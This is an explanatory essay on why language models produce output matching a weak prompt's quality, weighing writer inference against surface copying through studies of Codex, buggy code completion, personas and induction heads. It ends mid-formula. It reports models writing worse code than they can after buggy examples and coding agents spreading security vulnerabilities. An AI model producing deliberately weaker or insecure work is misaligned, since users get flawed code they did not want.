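# Why language models match the quality of a weak prompt: inferring the writer or continuing the text

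## Weak prompts followed by weak output

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It starts from a prompt, such as a question, an unfinished essay or a file of code, and what it writes depends heavily on how good that prompt is. It tends to continue careless code with more careless code. It also tends to answer a question wrong after a run of wrong answers, even if it can answer the same question correctly when asked it alone. Prompt-matched quality is the tendency of a model's output to be as good or as bad as the text before it, within the limits of what the model can do.

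The tendency has persisted through several generations of models. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents (programs that read and edit a software project largely on their own) built on 2026 models write insecure code more often when the project already contains insecure code. This is a practical problem because the people who most need help often have flawed drafts. It is also puzzling because the same model does better work when given better text.

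### How a model predicts text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, its developers run it over an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next. This task is called next-token prediction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) stress in *Inverse Scaling* that it is far from most of the jobs people later give a model. A model does those jobs well only to the extent that good prediction carries over to them.

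A language model supplies P(X|C), the probability of a continuation X given a context C. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) gives the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, after which a model gives very high probability to 64 and 65. The calculation does not reward a continuation for being good. If buggy code in the training text tends to come before more buggy code, an accurate predictor that has just read buggy code will predict more bugs.

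A model with only this training is a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant model by training it further to answer users as an assistant, often by rewarding replies that people prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages as learning to simulate many characters and then drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. The difference matters for whether a model matches the quality of its prompt, because a base model's training doesn't favor good continuations over likely ones, while an assistant model has had at least some training that does.

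The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each successive layer updates. Every layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier tokens to the current position.

To find out what the activations encode, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from them. The background to *REAL* (2025) describes a common use, which is to fit a probe to each attention head and rank the heads by how well they predict some behaviour. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a property. In notation adapted slightly from *Angular Steering* (2025), the activation $h$ becomes $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction of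 length one that represents the property and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model does without it. The simplest way to ablate an attention head is to set its output to zero, one of two methods in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025). Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $d$: $h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$.

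### The Codex experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reports an early controlled demonstration that a model's output can match the quality of its prompt. The paper introduced Codex, a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters, further trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code from GitHub. Codex still predicted the next token; only its training data had changed. The team tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems they wrote for the purpose. Each problem gives a function's name and a docstring, an English description that usually includes a few example inputs and outputs. The model writes the body of the function, and an attempt is correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, 7.7 on average. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, a weak result by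 later standards.

For the experiment on flawed prompts, the team took the first 30 problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then gave Codex 158 HumanEval tasks under several conditions. The task came after three solved problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, or with no solved problems before it. The team drew the examples at random from the 30 and never included the task being tested. Some prompts also had a comment line just before the task, telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, was 0.2, low enough that the model mostly picks the most likely token.

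The bugs were mistakes a tired programmer might make, such as off-by-one errors and one-character slips, in code that runs but returns the wrong result. One of the sample functions should sort the letters of each word while leaving the words and spaces in place. The buggy solution uses the variable for the whole string instead of the one for the current word, a difference of one letter. It returns the right result for "Hi" and "hello", two of the three examples in its docstring, but fails on the third, "Hello World!!!".

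Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Codex also did much worse with no examples than with correct ones, so some of the gap may be due to help from the correct examples. The score with no examples is a better baseline for measuring the harm from buggy ones.

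The growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more susceptible to buggy examples. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out two years later that correctness after buggy examples still rises with model size, but falls further behind correctness after prompts without bugs. If, for illustration, buggy examples made every model lose a fifth of its correct answers, a model that solves 10% of the problems would lose 2 percentage points and one that solves 30% would lose 6, so the gap would triple even though both models were equally susceptible.

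Beyond the drop in scores, Chen and colleagues claimed that the model could have written better code for these tasks and did not. They treated this as a failure of alignment (the fit between what the system does and what its user wants) rather than incompetence. They gave two conditions that together are enough to show such a failure: the model can produce the output the user would prefer, and it can tell situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the weaker one. They defined capability broadly, counting a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, by a small amount of further training, or by some other method that draws on what is already in the model.

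There is good evidence that Codex could write better code than it sometimes did. In tests, the same model produced fewer bugs after correct examples. The evidence that it could recognise when to write correct code is weaker, because it rests on the plausible but untested assumption that a little further training would easily teach Codex to detect the instruction to do so. The team wrote informally that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user. For the same reason, they expected confused code in a prompt to lead to confused code in the output, and insecure code to lead to insecure code.

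### Two explanations

Continuing the prompt can happen in at least two ways, and the Codex scores fit both.

Author inference is the explanation that the model estimates properties of the prompt's writer, including competence, and predicts text that such a writer would produce. Three functions with mistakes suggest a programmer who makes mistakes, so the next function will probably contain one too. The new mistake may be of a different kind, since someone who confuses two variables in one function may forget to handle an empty list in the next. The strong form of the explanation requires a competence estimate, an internal quantity that represents how good the writer is, applies across topics, and affects the output. More precisely, the writer can be treated as a hidden cause of the text, with the model weighing candidate writers by how well each accounts for the prompt.

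The surface continuation explanation is that the model copies or extends the prompt's wording, structure and local style without inferring anything about the writer. If the earlier functions are single lines that never check for empty input, the model writes another single line without the check. Some known components could do part of this, including induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next.

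Repetitive Algebra, a task from the contest McKenzie and colleagues ran to find cases where larger models do worse, illustrates how continuing the text can lead to errors even when the prompt's writer seems competent. The prompt contains nine easy equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a last equation for the model to solve, whose answer is again 39. All the worked answers are correct, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the writer. In several model families, larger models did worse than smaller ones, relying on the most recent answer instead of solving the equation. GPT-4 got nearly all of the problems right, so this crude copying fades in at least some stronger models.

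*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) reports a result that seems to fit author inference better, though a change in format could also explain it. The paper tested models on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, with and without a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. With the conversations, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote noticeably better code, and the smaller models wrote worse code. The paper attributes the general effect of such prompts to models taking on the style and persona implicit in the text. On that account, the accurate assistant in the conversations led the larger models to write more accurate code. But the prompt also presented each problem as a human's request to an assistant, and a change of format can alter scores by itself. On a separate test of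 predicting the last word of a passage, formatting mattered far more than the fourteen conversations did.

McKenzie and colleagues' account of the Codex result fits both explanations. They hold that, in the training text, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs, so predicting bugs imitates the data better. A model could exploit this pattern by inferring what the programmer is like or by continuing the code in the prompt. The pass rates that Chen and colleagues report count failures without sorting them by kind, and sorting them would help to tell the two explanations apart. Some errors in a prompt are inapplicable, meaning that the new task gives no opportunity to repeat them. If prompts full of inapplicable errors still lead to worse work, literal copying is not the reason.

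### Four rival causes

More ordinary causes can also make a weak prompt yield weak output, and any test of the two explanations has to exclude them first.

A clumsy request often leaves things out, and even an able reader can't supply a requirement that nobody stated. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents. It compared polished problem reports from standard benchmarks with requests that developers really type. Of the real requests, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem, against 7% of the benchmark reports. The study then rebuilt 381 benchmark tasks to vary the information and the writing style separately. Cutting the information down to what real users provide, and putting it in their casual style, lowered seven models' solve rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Casual rewording with all the information kept made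 no significant difference in any of eight comparisons. Leaving the desired behaviour out of a bug report lowered the solve rate by 8 points.

Those numbers are a reason for caution about treating a poor result after a poor request as a sign that the model has judged its user less competent. But they are weaker evidence about author inference than they may seem, because casual phrasing is a poor indicator of incompetence (plenty of expert programmers type "this crashes, fix it") and the rewriting preserved the code, error messages and file paths, where incompetence would show. In the Codex experiment, the task description was the same whatever came before it, so missing information cannot explain most of the gap, though correct examples may have helped slightly by showing the model how literally to take a docstring.

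A model may do badly after flawed text merely because it has seen little text like it. It would then be unable to write good code in that situation, and the claim that it could do better would be wrong. Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves and considered it probably the most important subtlety in their result. They replied that GitHub contains plenty of poor code and that they had designed the bugs to be of a kind that is common there.

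The reply is reasonable but not proven. The filters on the training data removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but would not have removed files for ordinary mistakes. The data also seems to have included code by programmers who doubted their own work, since a sister model that the team trained to write docstrings produced lines such as "I just found this function online". The design supports the reply too, because a file with three solved puzzles followed by a fourth is equally unusual whether the three solutions are correct or buggy, and a buggy solution may differ from a correct one by a single character.

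However, a bug can be common even if the setting it appears in is rare. Careful docstrings with worked examples, each followed by a function that contradicts one of those examples, may be scarce on GitHub even though careful docstrings and wrong functions are both common. The team argued from what the data must contain and did not report the probability the model assigned to the buggy prompts, which would have been a direct check. The growth of the gap with model size doesn't settle the matter either, for the arithmetical reason above. Unfamiliarity seems to be a minor contributor to the Codex result, though this judgment rests more on plausibility than on measurement.

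A model that has to continue code containing a mistake may be unable to finish it well, however good the model is. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show how large this effect can be in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took reference solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced one operator with its opposite (a plus with a minus, for instance), kept the changes that made the program fail a test, and cut the program off after the altered line. This produced buggy-HumanEval, a set of 1,896 flawed beginnings, each paired with a correct version. Four models from the CodeGen and InCoder families then completed the programs. The figures are the percentage of single attempts that passed every test.

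| Model (parameters) | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million) | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen (2 billion) | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| InCoder (1 billion) | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder (6 billion) | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

One wrong operator in the starting code lowered pass rates from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%, below what the models reached with no code to build on. On a companion set made from real rejected submissions to programming contests, pass rates fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

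The failures suggest something other than prompt-matched quality, although the table could be read as an extreme form of it. Dinh and colleagues inspected the output of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen and found that in 90% of the flawed cases it failed to react to the bug, and its common completions stayed the same. The model attached a normal ending to a beginning that no longer suited it, and since it can only add text, the wrong operator stayed in place. It could sometimes recover. After a changed comparison, one completion solved the problem a different way and produced a correct program. The test mostly measures whether a model notices a bug and can write code that works around it.

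Later work on real projects has a related problem. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-4 correctly completed 12.27% of bug-prone pieces of code and 29.85% of ordinary ones, and 44.44% of the bugs that the seven models produced were identical to bugs from the projects' own history. But the code where programmers once made mistakes may be harder for both people and models. The Codex experiment avoids the problem of asking a model to continue a function that is already broken, because its buggy functions were complete and solved other problems, and the model started a new function.

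A person who shows a model three functions and asks for a fourth may well want the fourth to look like the others, as is normal in professional work. A model that keeps to a project's style, flaws included, may be doing what it thinks the user wants. Sun and colleagues found that current agents repeat existing vulnerabilities more when the prompt tells them to follow the existing style. When asked to explain a vulnerable choice, the agents pointed to another place in the code in 76.5% of cases. These explanations come after the fact and may not give the real cause, but they fit with agents trying to do what the user wants.

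Codex, by contrast, was told to write correct code whatever came before, and the instruction barely helped. If a human contractor had responded this way, we could rule out that they were only being accommodating, but Codex had no training in following instructions. As a predictor of Python files, it would treat the instruction as one more comment, and a comment saying that the previous code may contain bugs is, if anything, a reason to expect more bugs. Examples can also imply a request without stating it. In another task from the contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran, the prompt shows ten bets, each with a correct verdict on whether it was a wise decision, and all the wise bets happened to win while all the unwise ones lost. Given an unwise bet that won, many of the larger models called it a good decision, apparently because they took the question to be whether the player won. Three buggy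 functions before a task could similarly imply a request for buggy code.

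## Inferring the writer from the prompt

A prompt full of mistakes is evidence about whoever wrote it, and probability theory gives author inference an exact form. Let $w$ stand for a kind of writer, with $C$ the context and $X$ its continuation, as before. Then

$$P(X \mid C) = \sum_{w} P(X \mid w, C)\,P(w \mid C).$$

The probability of the next text is a sum over kinds of writer. Each term is the probability that a writer of kind $w$ would produce that text, multiplied by the probability that such a writer wrote the page so far, $C$. By Bayes' rule, the second probability is proportional to $P(C \mid w)\,P(w)$, where $P(C \mid w)$ is the probability that such a writer would have produced $C$ and $P(w)$ is the share of such writers in the population.

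### A worked example

Suppose 20% of programmers are weak and put a bug in 50% of their functions, while the other 80% are competent and put a bug in 10%. Suppose also that each programmer's bugs occur independently from one function to the next. Before reading anything, an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 to a bug in the next function.

Now suppose the file contains three buggy functions. A weak programmer produces three in a row with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and a competent one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Multiplying by the population shares gives 0.025 and 0.0008, so the probability that the programmer is weak is 0.025/0.0258, or about 0.97. The predicted bug rate for the fourth function rises from 0.18 to about 0.49. Three correct functions would lower the probability of a weak programmer to 0.04 and the predicted bug rate to about 0.12. This change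 in the bug rate is smaller because the probability of a competent programmer was already 0.8.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that the programmer is weak start at 0.25 (one weak programmer for every four competent ones). Each buggy function multiplies the odds by 5 (0.5/0.1), and each correct one multiplies them by 0.56 (0.5/0.9). On a logarithmic scale the multiplications become additions, so each buggy function adds a fixed amount of evidence that the programmer is weak, and each correct one subtracts a fixed amount.

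The predicted bug rate in this example can't exceed 0.5, the rate of the worst programmers in the population. If a model reads a few buggy functions and then puts a bug in nearly every function it writes, either the population includes much worse programmers or something other than author inference is affecting its output.

The formula holds for any text produced by different kinds of writer, whatever the machine predicting it does inside, so it is not itself a claim about language models. In the example, the forecast depends only on how many buggy and how many correct functions have appeared, so a network that had memorised a table of bug counts and next-bug rates would make identical predictions without representing a programmer. A network that did represent the programmer would predict differently only in new situations, such as a different kind of mistake or a different subject, where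 the table has no entry but an estimate of the programmer still applies.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, set out when a network has to agree with the formula. The training sequences must come from a two-stage process that first draws a hidden source from a fixed population and then generates the whole sequence from it. The predictor with the lowest next-token loss on such data is exactly the mixture. A network reaches it only with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training, and otherwise approximates it. For internet text, the hidden source could equally be a person, a website, a genre or a software project.

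### Andreas's encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, created a dataset in which the hidden source of each text is an author. It contains 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each a list of ten statements by a single author. There are three equally common types of author: A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The article does not state its author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the one behind current language models) to predict these articles one statement at a time.

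The articles the network wrote contradicted one another, as those in the encyclopedia do. Of these articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the training data. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of articles it had not seen. That is probably close to the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen. Even the best possible reader will then guess wrong, which limits accuracy to about 98%. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time and like an O-type author the rest of the time.

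He made two general claims about language models. The first is that current models, when predicting text, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. The second is that these representations causally affect what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

The encyclopedia supports both claims, but its network had little to learn besides the types. Its writers also differ in what they believe, not in how well they write. For evidence from real models, Andreas relied on published experiments. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to an extreme value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested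 models on questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. A prompt in which a careful "Professor Smith" answers unrelated questions raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20%.

Of the three results, this last one is closest to prompt-matched quality, because neither prompt contained anything about the test questions, so the model had no wrong answer to copy. But the helpful prompt stated that the professor wanted to tell the truth, so the model did not have to infer that intention. Andreas described his examples as narrow slices of belief and intention, and he attributed many model errors to failures to infer a writer or to make use of one.

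### How quickly the estimate moves

If models weigh up different kinds of writer, their behaviour should follow a predictable curve as the number of examples grows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured that curve, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model. The tests mainly used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set built around a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each question asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. The prompt held up to 128 questions, each already answered in the assistant's turn as the persona would answer it, and the team recorded the probability that the model would answer a new question the same way the persona would. The matching answer was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model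 would gain nothing by repeating the most common answer.

The team weighed two hypotheses, the persona and its absence, and modelled the odds $o$ on the persona as

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds before any examples, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence and $\alpha$ is a discount. In the last term, $m$ is the strength of a steering vector for the persona and $a$ measures how much that vector matters. With no steering and $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the calculation for the two kinds of programmer, with $b = \log 0.25$ and $\gamma = \log 5$.

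Under Bayes' rule alone, every example would count in full. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve as a power of context length, more slowly than a full count would imply. One possible reason is that examples in a single prompt are not independent. For example, a reader learns less about a programmer from three functions written in one bad afternoon than from three written in different months.

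In the programmer example, a discount of $\alpha = 0.5$ (chosen for easy arithmetic) makes three buggy functions count as √3, or about 1.7.

| Functions already in the file | Weak programmer, full count | Next bug, full count | Weak programmer, discounted | Next bug, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| One buggy | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Three buggy | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
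| Nine buggy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Three correct | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With this discount, nine buggy functions have the effect that three had before, so the model reaches the same end point later.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to each set of questions and compared the predictions with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The correlation averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took up a persona after only a few examples. Steering moved the whole curve earlier or later, as a change in $b$ would, but very strong steering broke this pattern and pushed the answers towards chance.

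The fit is impressive, but the test was limited. The team held back some steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the others, within the same persona and the same kind of question. They also fitted averages over many random prompts rather than single answers. The result shows that the formula has the right shape, but not that an estimate formed on one subject carries over to another, as a competence estimate would have to.

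### Whether a good fit identifies a writer

The study also includes a task without a persona, in which the examples give evidence about a labelling rule. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the prompt's examples are switched round, so it has to learn the new scheme. The same formula predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.96, though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

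If a person who uses the labels in a scrambled way counts as a kind of writer, then "writer" means no more than "whatever produced this pattern", and author inference would lose the predictions that distinguish it from surface continuation. The formula describes how evidence for a hypothesis adds up in a prompt, but a mechanism that copied the pattern in the examples, more strongly with each matching example, could produce a similar curve.

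In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the persona questions and found a direction in its activations for each of three personas. They expressed the model's state as a weighted mixture of these directions. Each persona had a weight of one third when the prompt had no examples, and after 128 statements by one persona, that persona's weight was 0.95. The probabilities in the mixture formula should behave this way, but the correct probabilities are unknown for a real language model, so Yan and colleagues count this only as qualitative support.

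They also trained small networks on dice rolls and similar sequences, where they could calculate the correct probabilities, and the weights followed those probabilities closely. When the training sources were varied enough, a network could also predict sequences from a source it had not seen in training, using statistics of the current sequence such as how often each face of the die had come up. The two abilities were in nearly separate parts of the activations. Removing one part eliminated what the network had learned about familiar sources but mostly preserved its predictions for unfamiliar ones, and removing the other had the opposite effect. Recognising a familiar source resembles a simple version of author inference, while counting outcomes in the current sequence resembles surface continuation. A language model may well do both, in proportions that depend on how familiar the prompt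 is.

### What author inference needs

For author inference to explain prompt-matched quality, four things have to be true:

1. In the training data, errors cluster by writer, so that one mistake makes a different mistake by the same person more likely.
2. The model forms an estimate of the writer from the prompt.
3. The estimate is shared across topics, so that evidence from one subject changes predictions about another.
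4. The estimate affects what the model writes.

There is decent evidence that errors cluster by writer. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated an older study of code posted on Stack Overflow. Of 75,779 users, 17% had posted code with a known type of security weakness, and a quarter of that group accounted for 72.4% of the flawed versions. More active users were less likely to post flawed code. In the older study, repeat offenders kept making the same type of mistake, but the replication found they were just as likely to make different types. This matters because a model would learn to expect new types of mistakes from a writer only if writers were generally careless, rather than in the habit of repeating one mistake.

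Software projects show a similar pattern. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) found that, in most of the projects it examined, the share of a developer's changes that introduced bugs fell with the number of changes the developer had made. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) found that faulty changes to the Linux kernel came from authors who had contributed for a markedly shorter time, or contributed markedly less, than average. None of these studies covered the files used to train language models, where several people may have worked on one file. A model might gain as much from estimating the quality of a project as from estimating the skill of a person.

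It is hard to show that a model forms an estimate of the writer. Y. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model keeps an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared those probes with a simple classifier that used no language model and saw only short sequences of words and letters from the conversation. For education, the published probe scored 0.96 and the simple classifier 0.97, and the scores for the other three attributes were just as close. The probes that the 2024 study had used for steering did worse than the simple classifier on every attribute. The model may still have a picture of its user, but probe accuracy can't establish that when the attributes can be predicted from the wording alone.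 The same caution applies to any probe for competence trained on clumsy and polished prompts.

If a model uses one estimate of the writer's competence across topics, a single piece of evidence from one topic should affect its answers on others. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests this kind of generalisation, though not with writers. The model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right" and learns whether it was correct. Then, without warning, all four correct answers reverse. A learner that treats each word separately has to relearn all four, whereas one that tracks a hidden rule gets one answer wrong and then gets the other three right, before seeing them under the new rule. In some sessions the language models did this, with about 80% accuracy on the first word after the error, against more than 90%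 for people. The models' figure is inflated, because the researchers selected those sessions by performance on that same trial. It is more telling that such sessions were much rarer among models than among people, and that they became more common as models grew. The equivalent for competence would be that a wrong date in a history answer makes the model's arithmetic worse.

Showing that a model's estimate of the writer affects its output requires steering or ablation. In Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, for example, changing the network's state changed which author it wrote like. Models trained on chess games provide similar evidence for skill, and experiments with truthful and untruthful personas look for the same kind of effect in ordinary text. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. A model could accurately estimate how educated a writer is without using that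 estimate when it writes code.

### The user and the assistant are different writers

When a base model continues a file, the person who wrote the beginning has presumably written the rest, so bugs in the beginning count directly against what follows. A conversation has two writers. If $u$ is the kind of user and $a$ the kind of assistant, the formula becomes

$$P(X \mid C) = \sum_{u,a} P(X \mid u, a, C)\,P(u, a \mid C).$$

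A badly written question is evidence about $u$, but the answer comes from $a$. The question can lower the quality of the answer in two ways. Users and assistants of similar quality may tend to appear together in the training text, as on a forum where careless questions attract careless replies. Or a competent assistant may use simpler words and less detail for a user who seems to be struggling, which a grader may mark down even if it suits the reader. Mistakes in the assistant's own earlier turns are evidence about $a$ itself, as were the persona answers in the study by Bigelow and colleagues. Code that a user pastes in may have been written by a third person.

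Models seem to represent the user and assistant roles differently. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference in activations as a "user" direction. Steering along this direction in one middle layer raised the model's messages from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale of how much they read like a real user's, and steering the opposite way lowered them to 1.05. The direction pointed modestly away from most of the typical assistant traits they tested, such as being cooperative and rational. The scale measured brevity, informality and how gradually a message gives out information, so the experiment separates the roles but doesn't measure skill.

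The model also starts with strong expectations about the assistant as a writer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant character to one direction in the activations and finds that some conversations make a model drift away from it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report that personas a model takes on at a user's request keep the assistant's core set of internal features, while characters in the stories it writes lack it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) measured the surprisal that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct assigned to each token of text it had written earlier in the voice of a pirate, a dragon or some other character. Under the default assistant, surprisal was high at first and fell as evidence built up that the assistant was not the speaker. G. suggests that the model compares each character with the assistant by something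 like Bayes' rule, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't identify a mechanism.

Bad examples change the prediction less when a weak assistant is less probable to begin with. Suppose only one assistant in a thousand is weak, instead of one in five, and the other numbers from the first example stay the same. Three buggy functions in the assistant's earlier turns now raise the probability of a weak assistant only to 0.11 and the predicted bug rate from 0.10 to 0.14. Five raise the bug rate to 0.40. On this account, training a model to be a good assistant would protect it from a few bad examples but much less from a long run of them.

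People in conversation pick up each other's style, so a model that accurately predicts the other speaker should mirror the user to some extent. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared the results with what the original speaker had said. The models often mirrored more than the original speaker. They matched the length of the other speaker's last turn significantly more closely in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused more of its words in 79.2%. A good estimate of the second speaker would reproduce the human amount of mirroring, so the excess suggests something more like copying, or the other speaker's style carrying over into the model's reply. The excess was generally smaller in models trained to follow instructions, though they repeated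 names more.

The effect of a user's weak English on a model's answers is now fairly well measured. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Misspellings and grammatical errors in the requests largely did not carry over to the answers, but weak organisation and poor vocabulary did. Each one-point increase in one aspect of a request's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

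That pattern rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which errors in the prompt become errors in the answer. It is consistent with a model that adjusts to its reader, or one that infers a disorganised exchange from a disorganised request. But the prompts with the lowest marks for content were deliberately vague or off topic, so part of the loss in quality may come from requests that gave too little information. In pairs of prompts matched for meaning, organisation had almost no effect on the quality of the answer, but content, vocabulary and spelling still had an effect.

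## Copying and continuing the text in the prompt

Surface continuation needs no estimate of a writer, and in its simplest form it needs only counts of which tokens tend to follow which. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from the last few by looking up what usually followed them in the training text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how well such rules describe a language model. The rules gave the same top prediction as the model for 79% of tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and for 68% in Wikipedia. Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule separately for each token, so these figures show how much of the output local statistics could describe, which is probably more than they cause.

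Models also pick up statistics from the prompt. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small networks were trained to predict sequences in which they could learn which token tended to follow which only from the sequence so far. Early in training, they gave every token equal probability. Later they favoured tokens that had been common in the sequence, and then they switched abruptly to predicting from how often each token had followed the current one. A model with this ability will omit more checks after reading code that omits them, even if it knows nothing about programmers.

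Register and layout can carry over in the same way. If a file indents with two spaces and names its variables with single letters, the next function probably will too, because most files in the training text keep their indentation and naming consistent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models wrote most formally in a school setting and least formally for a vlog, as measured by features such as Latin-derived vocabulary. Inferring the writer would explain this equally well, since students and vloggers are different writers.

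Assistant models don't continue everything they read. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same risky financial advice into prompts in different formats and measured how often the model then behaved badly more broadly. The rate was 3.9% when the advice appeared as a log of an assistant's replies and 0% when it appeared in documents. Asking the model to continue the preceding style raised these rates to 52.3% and 68.0%, but the same request after harmless content did not produce bad behaviour. If the model simply copied whatever was in the prompt, it would have responded to the advice without being asked. The increase looks more like the model doing what it infers the user wants, which is a competing explanation for why models match a prompt's quality.

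### How an induction head works

Exact copying is the best-understood form of surface continuation. Suppose a prompt contains token A followed by token B, and later contains A again. An induction head makes B more likely to come next, whatever A and B are. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer, and the two work as follows:

1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the activations. The position that holds B now also carries a mark showing that A came before it.
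2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B forward and raises its probability as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because a head compares only what two positions already contain, and before the first step the position of B contains nothing about A. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this by changing the architecture so that each position presented a blend of its own token and the previous one. With the first step built in, even one-layer models developed the ability. In large models the mechanism is more complicated, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

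Researchers find induction heads by testing them on meaningless text. They give the model a sequence of $N$ random tokens twice in a row. At each token of the second copy, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that came next in the first copy. The average is the induction score, which Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define in a form equivalent to

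$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

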